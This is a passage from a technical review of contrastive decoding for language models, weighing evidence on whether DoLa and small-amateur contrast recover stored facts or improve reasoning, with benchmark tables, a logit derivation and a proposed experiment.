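DoLa raises accuracy on attempted questions by 13 or 14 points at every size, which suggests that it does more than change how often the model answers. If the 33B model's existing answers had stayed the same, about 80% of its new answers would have to be true to produce this gain, twice the model's usual rate. The gain from subtracting LLaMA-7B is harder to interpret, because the model then attempts fewer questions, and these may be the easier ones.

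These figures depend on a fine-tuned GPT-3 judge that made some obvious mistakes. For the 33B model with ordinary decoding, the judge marked 69.0% of the answers as informative, although 38.1% were refusals. Those shares add up to more than 100%, so at least 7% of the answers must have been refusals that the judge marked as informative.

### Weaknesses of *TruthfulQA*

In one example, LLaMA-33B was asked how people can contact the dead. With ordinary decoding it recommended séances, Ouija boards and mediums, while with DoLa it answered that there is no known scientific way to do it. The DoLa answer is better, but answers of this kind often score well on *TruthfulQA* because many of its questions assume something false and the right response is to deny it.

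*Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) measured how far such patterns reveal which answers are true in the newer two-answer version of the benchmark, which has 790 questions. A simple classifier, given only six surface features of an answer and not the question, identified true answers with 68.9% accuracy. The features mostly concerned negation, hedging and length. Without the count of negative words, accuracy fell to 62.5%.

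Larger models can find more clues. According to Namjoo and colleagues, *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) trained Qwen3-4B on the answer options alone, and it reached 83% on the same version. These classifiers learned from labelled answers, which DoLa doesn't have. A decoding method would benefit from the same clues only if the subtraction happened to favour them, as it can with length. Negation could plausibly be one such clue, since a contrast that made a model more likely to say "no" or "nothing" would raise its score without improving its knowledge of the subject.

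Namjoo and colleagues removed the question pairs whose answers were easiest to guess from the six features, leaving 476 on which those features do barely better than chance. Running layer contrast on both the full set and this subset would test whether its gain came from negation or hedging. If it did, the gain should mostly disappear on the subset.

Other faults in *TruthfulQA* affect absolute scores more than comparisons between decoding methods. *BenchMarker* (2026), a tool that checks multiple-choice tests for flaws, found that 47% of *TruthfulQA* is online and that such exposure tends to raise accuracy across the benchmarks it checked. A model that has memorised an answer should do well with or without contrastive decoding, which leaves less room for improvement. *HalluLens* (2025), a set of hallucination tests, notes that some of *TruthfulQA*'s reference answers are wrong or out of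 date, so a method can lose points on those questions for correcting the model's answer.

### Tests of plain recall

Questions with one short answer avoid most of these problems, because a program can check the answer against a list of accepted answers. There appear to be no published results for DoLa on SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of short factual questions. DoLa made almost no difference on the older TriviaQA and Natural Questions in the PruneCD experiments.

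*The Alignment Paradox* examined high-confidence errors, defined as wrong answers whose tokens have an average probability of at least 0.95. Llama-3-8B-Instruct made 324 such errors on 4,422 questions from TriviaQA and PopQA, a set that includes many obscure people and works. Layer contrast removed 27 of them (8.3%), the best result among five methods that need no retraining. An error counted as removed if the model gave the right answer or declined to answer.

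The same setting kept 97.1% of the confident right answers, but the 2.9% it lost may outnumber the errors it removed. On the full set of 22,267 questions, a similar model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, gave about eight confident right answers for every confident error. At that ratio, there would be about 2,700 confident right answers alongside the 324 errors, and the setting would lose nearly 80 right answers while removing 27 wrong ones. Even the best settings in the paper's wider search produced a net gain of only two to four answers.

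This version of layer contrast was much simpler than DoLa. It subtracted a fifth of the logits of a fixed layer near the end of the model, without choosing a layer for each token. A layer that late usually agrees with the final one, and a weak subtraction would rarely overturn an answer that the model gives with 95% confidence. The result is therefore better evidence of how hard confident errors are to change than of how well DoLa recalls facts in general.

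## Does layer contrast recover stored facts or only re-rank likely words?

Layer contrast, with its usual plausibility limit, can only reorder tokens that are already likely under the final layer, so in one sense it does just re-rank. But a stored fact may be among those tokens, just below a common error. The dispute is over whether the early layer supplies information that moves the fact above the error, or whether the subtraction reorders the top tokens for reasons unrelated to truth.

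If contrast recovers facts, it should correct many errors on facts the model has stored and few on facts it lacks. It should also work better than random adjustments of the same size and better than subtracting an early readout from a different question. If contrast merely reorders likely words, its corrections should occur wherever two candidates are nearly tied, whether or not the model has stored the fact. Uninformed reordering should also spoil more answers than it fixes, provided the model's first choice is right more often than its second.

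### What the subtraction isolates

Each layer of a transformer adds to a running hidden state. Jiang, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *On Large Language Models' Hallucination with Regard to Known Facts*, write the update as

x_l = x_(l−1) + a_l + m_l.

Here a_l is the output of the layer's attention component, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and m_l is the output of its MLP, a small network that processes each position separately. Adding up the updates after the premature layer M gives x_N = x_M + D, where x_N is the final hidden state and D is everything the later layers added.

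The output head holds a vector w_t for each token t, and multiplying it by the hidden state gives the token's logit. If the head acted on the hidden state directly, the subtraction would give

w_t · x_N − w_t · x_M = w_t · D,

which is exactly the later layers' contribution to the token's score. DoLa subtracts log-probabilities, which gives the same ranking.

The complication is that the model rescales the hidden state before applying the head. Llama models divide it by its root mean square, r, a measure of its overall size. (They also multiply it by fixed weights, which can be absorbed into w_t.) The final logit is then z_N = w_t · x_N / r_N, the early one is z_M = w_t · x_M / r_M, and the difference becomes

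z_N − z_M = w_t · D / r_N − (1 − r_M / r_N) × z_M.

The first term is the later layers' contribution, as before. Hidden states usually grow with depth, so r_M is usually smaller than r_N, which makes the second term an extra penalty on tokens that the early layer favoured.

This penalty can change the answer by itself. Suppose the hidden state grows fourfold, the early logits are 8 for Seattle and 4 for Olympia, and the later layers add 10 to each city's final logit. The final logits are 8/4 + 10 = 12 and 4/4 + 10 = 11, so the model answers Seattle. The contrast scores are 12 − 8 = 4 and 11 − 4 = 7, so DoLa answers Olympia, even though the later layers contributed equally to both cities.

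The derivation does not show that D consists of facts. The later layers may raise a token's score because the model has retrieved a fact, because the word is common, or because tuning has taught the model a style of answer. They may also just make the prediction more confident. For example, if they doubled every logit, the contrast would rank the tokens exactly as the final layer does. When the early readout is nearly uniform, as in Llama 3.1, the later layers contribute almost the whole prediction, so isolating their contribution changes little.

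Whether layer contrast favours or penalises common words depends on how the early layer is read. Gupta and colleagues found very common words in early predictions when they used trained converters. When they applied the output head directly, as DoLa does, tokens outside the 1,000 most common dominated the early predictions. In Pythia 6.9B, this raw readout gave common words far less probability than the final layer did. Subtracting a converted readout would therefore penalise common words, whereas subtracting a raw one, as DoLa does, may favour them.

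Correcting for word frequency would probably not recover many facts. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Ruscio and Thompson (2026) tested eight Llama, Qwen and Mistral models on PopQA. In 67 to 82% of failures, the model's average final state already favoured the wrong token over the right one, and this bias correlated with word frequency. Yet removing the hidden-state direction most associated with frequency made the right first token the top prediction in only 1.7 to 5.4% of failures, compared with 0.5 to 2.1% for a random change of the same size.

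### How far down the list contrast can reach

The plausibility limit excludes any token whose logit is more than ln(1/α) below the top token's, or about 2.3 when α is 0.1. If the right token is further behind, DoLa can't choose it at that step, whatever the early layer predicts. Lowering α to 0.01 raises the limit to 4.6 logits but also admits more wrong tokens.

Gekhman and colleagues give an example of an answer that layer contrast probably cannot recover. They asked Gemma 2 9B which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus whose model number is also the name of a BMW engine. The model gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" 0.012, although a classifier trained on its hidden states ranked both correct answers, "Volvo Buses" and "Volvo", above all the wrong ones. These probabilities are for whole answers, while the limit applies to single tokens. But if "BMW" is one token, "Volvo" would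 need a probability of at least 0.076 to remain a candidate, more than six times its whole-answer probability.

On 7.2% of the questions, the classifier identified the right answer, but the model gave it a probability below 0.01 and never produced it in 1,000 samples. If that answer is a single token, DoLa can select it only when the top token's probability is below 0.1.

The limit constrains longer answers less because it applies to each token separately. An answer of three tokens, each with a probability of 0.14, has a probability of only 0.003, yet each token passes a limit of 0.1. Contrast could in principle produce an answer that sampling almost never would, if it chose the right token three times in a row.

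A correct first token often does not lead to a correct answer. Ruscio and Thompson raised the right token's support in the final hidden state to the level typical of the model's successful answers. This edit, which requires knowing the answer, put the right token first in 83 to 92% of failures, but when the models continued from there, only 31 to 38% of the full answers were correct. Some of the recovered first tokens also begin the names of other people or places. Unlike this edit, DoLa acts at every token, which is an advantage, but a gain in first-token accuracy would still overstate the number of facts it recovers.

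### Subtracting the word embeddings

Chuang and colleagues also tested DoLa with layer 0 as the only amateur. In LLaMA, the hidden state at layer 0 is just the embedding of the last token. If two questions both end in "Answer:", the layer-0 readout is the same for both, so this amateur has no information about what the model was asked. These are its scores on *TruthfulQA*, all without the final softmax:

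| Model | MC2, ordinary | MC2, layer 0 | MC2, DoLa | MC3, ordinary | MC3, layer 0 | MC3, DoLa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 40.6 | 61.7 | 63.8 | 19.2 | 30.1 | 32.1 |
| 13B | 43.3 | 62.3 | 64.9 | 20.8 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| 33B | 49.5 | 61.1 | 62.3 | 24.2 | 31.1 | 34.0 |
| 65B | 46.9 | 63.6 | 64.6 | 22.7 | 31.2 | 34.3 |

Subtracting the embeddings (layer 0) gives about 90% of DoLa's gain on MC2 and 67 to 84% of its gain on MC3. This gain can't be attributed to recovery just because the subtraction keeps any facts added by the layers above. The ordinary final prediction keeps them too, and it scores much lower.

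The length bonus is a more likely explanation. Da Silva and colleagues warn that, without the softmax, a longer answer can score higher or lower simply because its total includes more token scores. Chuang and colleagues calculated all the layer-0 and DoLa scores in the table without the softmax, so much of the gain may come from length rather than from anything in the embeddings.

Full DoLa improves on the layer-0 result by one to three points on MC2 and two to five on MC3. Based on these scores, that gain is roughly the most that can be attributed to anything the early layers computed about the question, and part of it may come from length.

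### Do right and wrong answers take different paths?

DoLa works only if the right answer's probability grows more than the wrong one's between the early layer and the last. Da Silva and colleagues tracked both probabilities through the layers on *TruthfulQA* and found that they stay low and then rise sharply at the same layer. They conclude that a contrast with early layers would be relatively uninformative.

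A plot of probabilities can't fully establish whether layer contrast recovers stored facts, because the contrast depends on ratios. Early-layer probabilities of 0.0001 for the wrong answer and 0.00001 for the right one both look like zero on the plot, but subtracting their logarithms improves the right answer's odds against the wrong one tenfold. DoLa's failure to improve most newer models is stronger evidence that such small differences usually don't track the truth.

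The main opposing evidence comes from Jiang and colleagues, who looked for facts that Llama 2 7B Chat got right with one prompt and wrong with another, so the model evidently had the fact in both cases. For example, it correctly completed "The expertise of Isaac Barrow is in the field of" with mathematics, but continued "What is Isaac Barrow's professional field? It is" by saying that this was not clear from the biographical information provided.

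They then tracked the first token of each answer through the layers, using the same direct readout as DoLa. For each kind of fact, they took the layer before the output at which the token most often ranked highly, and averaged the results:

| Token | Ranked first | In the top five |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer, successful prompt | 77.6% | 93.2% |
| Right answer, failed prompt | 31.3% | 56.7% |
| Wrong answer, failed prompt | 68.0% | 92.7% |

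With trained converters, the paths also differed in shape. The probability of right answers rose steeply around layer 20 of 32, while wrong answers had some probability from the first layers. A classifier given the probability curves from both kinds of readout distinguished correct outputs from hallucinated ones with 88% accuracy. The researchers split the curves into training and test sets at random, so curves for the same fact could fall into both, which may have raised the accuracy.

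Gupta and colleagues found that when a model correctly recalled an answer of several tokens, the first token took more layers to emerge than a single-token answer did. This difference disappeared when the answer was wrong. They suggest that producing a wrong answer takes less effort.

These results favour DoLa only when the layers are read with trained converters. Wrong answers then appear as early guesses, and if right ones arrive late, subtracting an early layer should penalise the guesses. In the direct readout, Jiang and colleagues' wrong answers became visible only in the last two layers, so subtracting an earlier layer would reward them for their large late rise.

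The classifier also solves a different problem from DoLa's. It compares the output of a successful prompt with that of a failed one, while DoLa has to compare two tokens within the failed prompt, where the right answer usually never surfaces. In 43% of the failures, the right answer was outside the top five even at the most favourable layer. A classifier like this could warn that an answer is probably wrong without indicating the right one.

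In some failures, the right token becomes likely around layer 20, and MLPs near the end of the model then suppress it. Layer contrast makes these cases worse. Suppose the right token's probability falls from 0.5 at layer 20 to 0.2 at the end, while a wrong token's rises from 0.1 to 0.6. The wrong token ends up three times as probable as the right one, and subtracting layer 20's log-probabilities makes it fifteen times as probable. A method that averages the layers, as SLED does, would suit these cases better.

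Ruscio and Thompson's results suggest that the middle layers contain the answer in a sizeable minority of failures. They compared the right first token with up to eight wrong answers of the same kind. With the direct readout, the right token was ahead in the middle layers in 23 to 42% of failures. A trained classifier put it ahead in 27 to 31%, compared with 10 to 15% for the same classifier trained on random labels. The wrong answer the model actually gave was not necessarily among those compared, so these figures don't show that the right token ever ranked first. A middle layer can still be a poor choice of amateur, because it may already support the fact.

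They also tested where in the network the missing support arises. For each of 18 to 45 facts per model, they found one prompt format that worked and another that failed. They copied the hidden state from the successful prompt into the failed one at the start of the last quarter of the layers, then let the model finish. This put the right token first in 56 to 89% of cases, while copying a hidden state from a different question did so in at most 12%.

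By that depth, the successful run already has most of what the failed run lacks. Copying only the MLP outputs from the last quarter of the layers also worked in 50 to 90% of cases, so late layers can carry facts, as DoLa assumes. But DoLa can use only the failed run, and it can't amplify support that the later layers of that run didn't supply.

### How much there is to recover

Gekhman and colleagues measure how much models know but don't express. They score a model's knowledge of a question as the share of right–wrong answer pairs in which the right answer ranks higher. They call knowledge hidden when a ranking based on hidden states scores higher than every ranking based on output probabilities. In their tests, a classifier trained on hidden states scored higher by an average of 40% in relative terms, ranging from 14% for Llama 3 8B to 57% for Gemma 2 9B.

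They also measured how much of this knowledge re-ranking could recover. Greedy decoding answered 21.2% of the questions correctly. Using the classifier to pick from 1,000 sampled answers raised this to 23.7%. When they also added the right answer to the pool if it was missing, the classifier picked correctly 32.0% of the time. Most of the potential gain therefore came from answers that the model almost never generates. Re-ranking gained only 2.5 points even with a trained classifier that scores whole answers, so DoLa, which uses no labels and works one token at a time, would probably not gain much more on questions like these.

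Some apparently hidden knowledge is already in the final logits. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked Qwen3-0.6B whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. The model answered "yes" every time, which was right for half of them. A classifier on its hidden states separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.96, but the gap between its logits for "yes" and "no" already reached 0.89. Moving the threshold on that gap raised accuracy from 50% to 81% without using any early layer.

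This was a test of logic, not factual recall, but it shows how a method could seem to recover knowledge by shifting a threshold. Villuri and colleagues also found that, when models write their own answers, ten visible features of the text can match or beat classifiers trained on hidden states. Estimates of hidden knowledge therefore need to control for the visible features of the answers.

Letting models reason in writing before they answer provides better evidence that stored facts are recoverable. In Calderon and colleagues' tests, this recovered 40 to 65% of the facts models had stored but couldn't recall directly. Written reasoning adds text to the prompt, so the model computes its answer from different input, whereas DoLa only rescores predictions the model has already computed.

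### An experiment to decide the matter

A decisive test would need facts that a model demonstrably has, and controls that separate factual information from other effects of the subtraction. It could combine methods from several of these studies:

1. **Test storage.** Use Calderon and colleagues' Wikipedia facts, and count a fact as stored if the model completes the original text correctly in most of eight attempts. Include LLaMA-7B, on which DoLa works, and several newer models.
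2. **Find the failures.** Ask a plain question about each fact with greedy decoding. Divide the wrong answers into those where the fact is stored and those where it isn't, and record whether the right token passes the plausibility limit.
3. **Apply DoLa** to the same questions, with layers and other settings chosen on different facts.
4. **Replace the subtraction with matched noise.** Keep the plausibility limit, but give the remaining tokens random adjustments with the same mean and spread as DoLa's.
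5. **Swap the early readouts.** Subtract the early readout from another question with the same format. This preserves general effects of word frequency and style but removes information about the question.
6. **Grade complete answers**, and count the right answers that each method spoils as well as the wrong ones it repairs.

If DoLa recovers facts, it should correct more failures on stored facts than either control, noise or swapped readouts, with little or no gain on facts that aren't stored. If it beats the noise but not the swapped readouts, its benefit comes from a general preference for certain words. If it beats neither, the early layer isn't supplying useful information. With 500 failures on stored facts, correction rates of 10% for DoLa and 5% for a control would differ by about three standard errors.

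The storage test could misclassify some facts, because the surrounding text may help a model guess. Ruscio and Thompson's prompt pairs are a stricter check on a smaller set. If the model answers correctly in one format and fails in another, it has almost certainly stored the fact. The question, the answer and the answer's frequency are the same in both formats.

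## Does contrast help reasoning more than factual recall?

Contrastive decoding with a small amateur model has improved performance on grade-school maths in several families of base models. Its effect on factual recall has ranged from a small loss to a small gain. Much of the evidence for this difference comes from a 2023 paper by O'Brien and Lewis that tested both.

### The 2023 results

Their experts were the four original LLaMA base models, and the amateur was a 1.5-billion-parameter model with the same architecture and training data. They set the contrast strength to 0.5 and the plausibility limit to 0.1, used greedy decoding, and put eight examples with written reasoning in the prompt. The table gives accuracy without and with contrast. SVAMP is another set of simple word problems, MATH contains much harder ones, and CommonsenseQA consists of everyday questions about the world.

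| Expert | GSM8K | SVAMP | MATH | CommonsenseQA | StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 10.7 → 14.3 | 27.3 → 31.5 | 3.0 → 2.9 | 40.0 → 37.3 | 59.2 → 58.3 |
| 13B | 17.4 → 22.7 | 39.4 → 43.1 | 4.2 → 3.8 | 60.4 → 58.5 | 64.5 → 65.5 |
| 30B | 35.3 → 43.1 | 55.9 → 59.3 | 6.9 → 8.1 | 66.4 → 62.8 | 68.7 → 67.6 |
| 65B | 51.0 → 56.8 | 69.1 → 67.8 | 10.6 → 10.3 | 77.5 → 77.1 | 69.5 → 71.5 |

GSM8K scores rose by four to eight points at every model size, while MATH scores hardly changed. O'Brien and Lewis suggest that contrast amplifies skills the expert has learned better than the amateur has, so it can't help with problems far beyond the expert's ability. CommonsenseQA scores fell at every size. Scores on StrategyQA, which requires both facts and reasoning, rose at two sizes and fell at two.

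They also used the contrasted scores to rank the answer choices in eight multiple-choice tests, with the 65B expert. HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a scene, rose from 84.2% to 87.4%, and to 88.0% at a contrast strength of 1. That was above the published scores of GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 Large. The harder ARC science questions rose from 56.1% to 59.5%, and the other six tests changed by a point or less. The paper reports that contrast raised the average from 72.4% to 74.9%, but the eight scores with contrast average 73.5%, so the gain was about one point.

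The HellaSwag gain may have little to do with common sense. An early language model generated the test's wrong endings, and a small amateur model may assign such text unusually high probability. Subtracting the amateur's scores would then penalise the wrong endings for sounding machine-written.

Contrast made factual recall slightly worse. On TriviaQA, accuracy fell from 72.2% to 69.9%, and on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, it fell from 60.0% to 57.8%, or 11 questions out of 500. O'Brien and Lewis noticed that TriviaQA's answer lists are incomplete, so they checked by hand 100 answers marked wrong from each method and found that nearly half were right. After correcting for this, accuracy still fell, from about 85.8% without contrast to 83.7% with it. On MMLU, the set of exam questions, contrast made almost no difference (63.5% and 63.4%).

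### What changed in the written reasoning

To see which mistakes contrast removes, O'Brien and Lewis classified the errors on 100 GSM8K problems by hand:

| Main error | Greedy decoding | With contrast |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 4 | 8 |
| Missing step | 22 | 20 |
| Misunderstood the problem | 24 | 21 |
| Excessive repetition | 4 | 3 |
| Total | 54 | 52 |

They conclude that contrast makes arithmetic worse but logical reasoning better. The error counts are too small to establish either claim, since missing steps and misunderstandings together fell by only five. A separate test supports the arithmetic claim. On bare multiplication and subtraction problems with numbers of up to four digits, contrast lowered accuracy at all four model sizes, though by less than a percentage point each time.

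The evidence about copying comes from a much larger sample, about 26,000 answers from each method. Answers written with contrast repeated fewer words from the question, and 51.1% of them were correct, compared with 44.6% of the others. The two sets were about equally long (217 and 215 characters on average) and followed the requested format about equally often, so length and formatting can't explain the gain. Less copying might explain it, because repeating the question adds nothing to the solution. But the drop in copying could also be a side effect of subtracting a model that copies a lot, with no influence on accuracy.

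The plausibility limit explains little of this improvement. When O'Brien and Lewis kept the limit and removed the subtraction, single sampled answers improved, as they did in the image tests. But the advantage disappeared under self-consistency, which samples many answers and takes the most common one. Full contrast still raised the 65B model from 68.0% to 74.0% under self-consistency with 20 samples. The gains in the first table can't come from the limit either, since they were measured against greedy decoding.

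### Why the DoLa paper found the opposite

Chuang and colleagues also contrasted a larger LLaMA model with a smaller one, and GSM8K accuracy fell. With LLaMA-7B as the amateur, accuracy dropped from 16.7% to 9.1% for the 13B expert, from 33.8% to 28.4% for 33B (the model O'Brien and Lewis call 30B), and from 51.2% to 44.0% for 65B. StrategyQA accuracy also fell at 13B and 33B but stayed the same at 65B.

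The two papers use different amateurs and contrast strengths. These are their GSM8K scores for the 65B expert. "Ratio alone" is the original rule, which is equivalent to an unlimited contrast strength.

| Paper | Amateur | Contrast strength | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and Lewis | None | – | 51.0 |
| O'Brien and Lewis | 1.5B | 0.25 | 57.7 |
| O'Brien and Lewis | 1.5B | 0.5 | 56.8 |
| O'Brien and Lewis | 1.5B | 1 | 44.6 |
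| O'Brien and Lewis | 7B, a tenth of the way through training | 0.5 | 57.0 |
| O'Brien and Lewis | 7B, fully trained | 0.5 | 49.9 |
| Chuang and colleagues | None | – | 51.2 |
| Chuang and colleagues | 1.3B | Ratio alone | 46.4 |
| Chuang and colleagues | 7B, fully trained | Ratio alone | 44.0 |

Replacing the 1.5B amateur with a fully trained 7B one lowers the score by about seven points at a strength of 0.5, which turns a gain into a small loss. The amateur has to be much less capable than the expert, but its parameter count doesn't matter in itself, because a 7B model early in its training works as well as the 1.5B one. *LightReasoner* (2025) also lists the need for a large capability gap as a limitation of contrastive decoding.

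Contrast strength matters at least as much for this expert. Doubling it from 0.5 to 1 lowers the score by 12 points, even with the small amateur. This helps explain why using a smaller amateur didn't fix the problem for Chuang and colleagues. With a 1.3B amateur, their results were slightly above the baseline at 33B (34.9%) but well below it at 65B. Strong contrast also worked better with the smaller expert in O'Brien and Lewis's tests, where the 30B model scored 42.0% at a strength of 1, up from 35.2%.

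The amateur's training may also affect the result. With amateurs from OpenLLaMA, a separately trained family, the 65B expert's score fell to between 38.8% and 41.8%, below its score with LLaMA-7B, even though some of these amateurs had only three billion parameters.

The prompt probably didn't cause the loss, because both papers used examples with written reasoning and their baselines for the same expert models differ by at most 1.5 points. The repetition penalty that Chuang and colleagues applied doesn't explain the loss either, because they found that it slightly improved the contrast between models.

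### DoLa's reasoning gains and an independent test

DoLa did better in the same experiments, raising StrategyQA accuracy at every model size and GSM8K accuracy at every size except 7B. Its largest GSM8K gain was 2.8 points at 65B, or about 37 of the 1,319 test problems. Chuang and colleagues attribute DoLa's advantage to the lowest layers lacking the reasoning ability that LLaMA-7B has.

Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Thorough Examination of Decoding Methods in the Era of LLMs*, tested both methods on Llama 2. Their amateur was TinyLlama, with 1.1 billion parameters, and they used the weighted rule with a limit of 0.1. They report each method's best setting for each dataset, which favours methods with settings to tune over greedy decoding. These are the GSM8K results:

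| Expert | Greedy | Beam search | Small amateur | DoLa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 13.9 | 17.2 | 17.2 | 15.4 |
| 13B | 28.8 | 29.6 | 33.4 | 28.6 |
| 70B | 57.4 | 59.4 | 63.9 | 61.3 |
| 7B Chat | 24.8 | 28.8 | 26.5 | 22.1 |
| 13B Chat | 34.6 | 39.7 | 36.6 | 33.1 |
| 70B Chat | 51.9 | 50.9 | 52.2 | 48.8 |

The results for base models agree with O'Brien and Lewis's. A weak amateur and a moderate contrast add three to seven points, and ordinary beam search does as well only at 7B. On the chat models, the gain shrinks to two points or less, and beam search does better at 7B and 13B. DoLa makes all three chat models worse, and Shi and colleagues found that the 7B chat model often failed to end its answers properly with DoLa.

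Tuning leaves less for any decoding method to change. The average entropy of Llama 2 7B's predictions on GSM8K was 1.05 for the base model and 0.27 for the chat model. When entropy is this low, the plausibility limit often leaves only one candidate.

A small amateur model adds little computation to a large expert. O'Brien and Lewis estimate that it adds 3% to the computation for the 65B model. Shi and colleagues found that generation took about 1.4 times as long with a 7B expert and a 1.1B amateur.

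### Models trained for long reasoning

Recent reasoning models write thousands of tokens before answering, and reinforcement learning has made them even more confident. Tan, Parascandolo and colleagues (2026) ran DoLa on three of them in *Restoring Exploration after Post-Training*, using six benchmarks in maths, science and programming, with 16 attempts per problem. With DoLa, average accuracy went from 78.2% to 77.8% for Qwen3-4B-Thinking, from 70.2% to 70.5% for MiMo-7B-RL, and from 83.7% to 84.0% for Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking. GSM8K now leaves little room for improvement, since even the 4B model scores 95% without DoLa.

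In Qwen3-4B-Thinking, the top token's probability typically exceeds 90%, so DoLa rarely has anything to re-rank. GPQA-Diamond was the only benchmark on which all three models improved, and its graduate-level science questions depend more on knowledge than the maths tests do. The gains of 0.5 to 0.8 points are too small to be strong evidence, but they don't suggest that layer contrast helps reasoning more than factual recall.

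Tan and colleagues' own method does roughly the opposite of DoLa: it adds the predictions of late middle layers to those of the final layer instead of subtracting those of an early layer. It raised the three averages by 1.1, 0.6 and 0.3 points, so it did no harm and may have helped a little.

If most tokens are already settled, it makes sense to apply the contrast only at the others. Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking by Subtraction*, do this with a single model in four steps:

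1. Measure confidence at each token by averaging the negative log-probabilities of the k likeliest candidates. A peaked prediction gives the runners-up tiny probabilities, so the average is high. With k = 2, probabilities of 0.98 and 0.01 give 2.3, and probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4 give 0.8.
2. Compare this confidence with that of recent tokens, and mark the token as low or high if it is near either end of the range.
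3. Keep a second copy of the text in which meaningless placeholders replace the high-confidence tokens. The amateur is the same model reading this damaged copy.
4. Subtract the amateur's logits at low-confidence tokens only, and leave every other prediction unchanged.

The experiment used Qwen3 models in reasoning mode on four sets of competition problems, with eight attempts per problem. Results for ordinary sampling are on the left of each arrow.

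| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | BRUMO 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 73.3 → 77.1 | 63.8 → 67.9 | 61.7 → 65.0 | 42.9 → 46.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 73.8 → 78.8 | 67.9 → 71.7 | 69.6 → 72.5 | 44.6 → 47.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 79.6 → 81.7 | 68.8 → 73.8 | 72.8 → 75.0 | 49.2 → 50.8 |

All 12 scores improved, by 3.4 points on average, and answers to the AIME problems became much shorter. Each set has only 30 problems, so any one gain could be chance, but chance is unlikely to explain all 12. The AIME 2025 gains are somewhat inflated, because Tang and colleagues chose the confidence thresholds on that set and report the best of four settings for each model. The average gain on that set is 4.3 points with the best settings and 2.7 points across all four, one of which gave Qwen3-8B no gain.

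The improvement may come from sharper predictions rather than from anything specific to the amateur. The damaged text makes the amateur's predictions flatter, and subtracting a flat prediction works much like lowering the temperature. The baseline sampled at temperature 0.6, and Tan and colleagues found that a related Qwen3-4B model solves fewer problems as the temperature rises. A simple control would be to lower the temperature at the same low-confidence tokens without an amateur, but Tang and colleagues don't report one. They also tested only maths, so their results can't show whether selective contrast also helps recall.

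*DoubtLess* (October 2026) uses contrast to shorten reasoning. While the model is thinking, the method adds the difference between a "brief" and a "verbose" prediction, which makes the model less likely to begin another round of checking. The method does not apply the contrast to the final answer.

### Reasoning and recall on the same model

O'Brien and Lewis compared reasoning and recall on one model with the same contrast settings. The 65B expert's score rose by 5.8 points on GSM8K but fell by 2.3 on TriviaQA and 2.2 on OpenBookQA. *PruneCD* also tested both kinds of task on one model, Mistral-7B-Instruct. Its method gained 2.6 points on GSM8K and matched or beat other decoding methods on question answering, so better reasoning doesn't have to mean worse recall.

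Shi and colleagues tested Llama 2 7B Chat on both GSM8K and *FActScore*, using a separate contrast strength for each. DoLa lowered the scores by 2.7 and 8.4 points respectively. Contrast with a small amateur model raised both by similar amounts, 1.7 points on GSM8K and 1.4 on *FActScore*. Recall may therefore have fallen in O'Brien and Lewis's tests partly because the contrast strength suited reasoning. The best strength varies between tasks, and using a single one lowered the method's average relative score on Llama 2 7B by 9%.

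The comparison in O'Brien and Lewis's paper also mixes up two things. GSM8K came with written reasoning, and the recall tests did not. When they removed the reasoning from the GSM8K prompt, contrast gave no consistent benefit. Their results for the 65B expert fall into four groups:

| | With written reasoning | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Maths problems | GSM8K +5.8 | GSM8K, no consistent gain |
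| Questions that need knowledge | CommonsenseQA −0.4, StrategyQA +2.0 | TriviaQA −2.3, OpenBookQA −2.2 |

Contrast seems to improve scores only when the model writes out its reasoning, but written reasoning doesn't guarantee a gain, since CommonsenseQA scores fell at every model size despite it. The missing experiment is TriviaQA with written reasoning, which could well turn out differently because written reasoning also helps models recall stored facts. The questions in Calderon and colleagues' tests took a single step to answer, so there was little to deduce, and reasoning recovered less than a fifth of the facts that models hadn't stored.

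### Shared shortcuts and missing facts

The difference may arise because reasoning errors are often shortcuts, such as repeating the question or skipping a step. A weak model makes the same errors, so the subtraction penalises them. The drop in copying is consistent with this explanation, as is the failure of the fully trained 7B amateur, which presumably makes fewer of these errors.

Another of O'Brien and Lewis's tests fits less well. They prompted the amateur with wrong solutions written by a 7B model, to make it imitate that model family's errors. Using the 65B expert as its own amateur with these prompts raised GSM8K accuracy by only one point, and adding them to the small amateur lowered accuracy from 56.8% to 54.7%. However, the bad examples weakened the 65B model less than intended. It still solved 41% of the problems with them, compared with 13.5% when it had no written reasoning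 to follow.

*How Contrastive Decoding Enhances Large Audio Language Models* (2026) measured the average probability the amateur gave to the first token of the expert's wrong answers. It was 0.66 when the expert wrongly claimed to hear no audio, 0.61 when it guessed, and 0.16 when it stated a wrong answer directly. Contrast worked best on the first two kinds of error, in which the expert hesitated. It had little effect on flawed reasoning, which began with an ordinary opening phrase and went wrong later. Whether the amateur shares an error evidently matters, but the shared errors in this study were hesitations rather than mistakes of logic.

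*Mitigating Query Shortcuts in Chain-of-Thought with Context-Aware Decoding* (2026) uses an amateur that takes the shortcut of answering from the question alone, while the expert also has its own written reasoning. Subtracting the amateur's predictions favours answers that the reasoning made more likely. This should help when the reasoning is good but the model's answer doesn't follow from it, but not when the reasoning itself is wrong.

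The other half of the explanation, that contrast can't amplify a fact the expert lacks, can account for the lack of a gain on recall but not for a loss. If the expert lacks the fact, changing its guess should do no harm on average. For TriviaQA to fall by two points, contrast must have replaced right answers with wrong ones more often than the reverse. The "obvious blindness" described earlier would do that, because the amateur has also learned many famous facts. The losses should then be concentrated among well-known answers. O'Brien and Lewis could have checked this but didn't report it. Arithmetic may behave like recall for the same reason, since a small model has also learned many simple sums.

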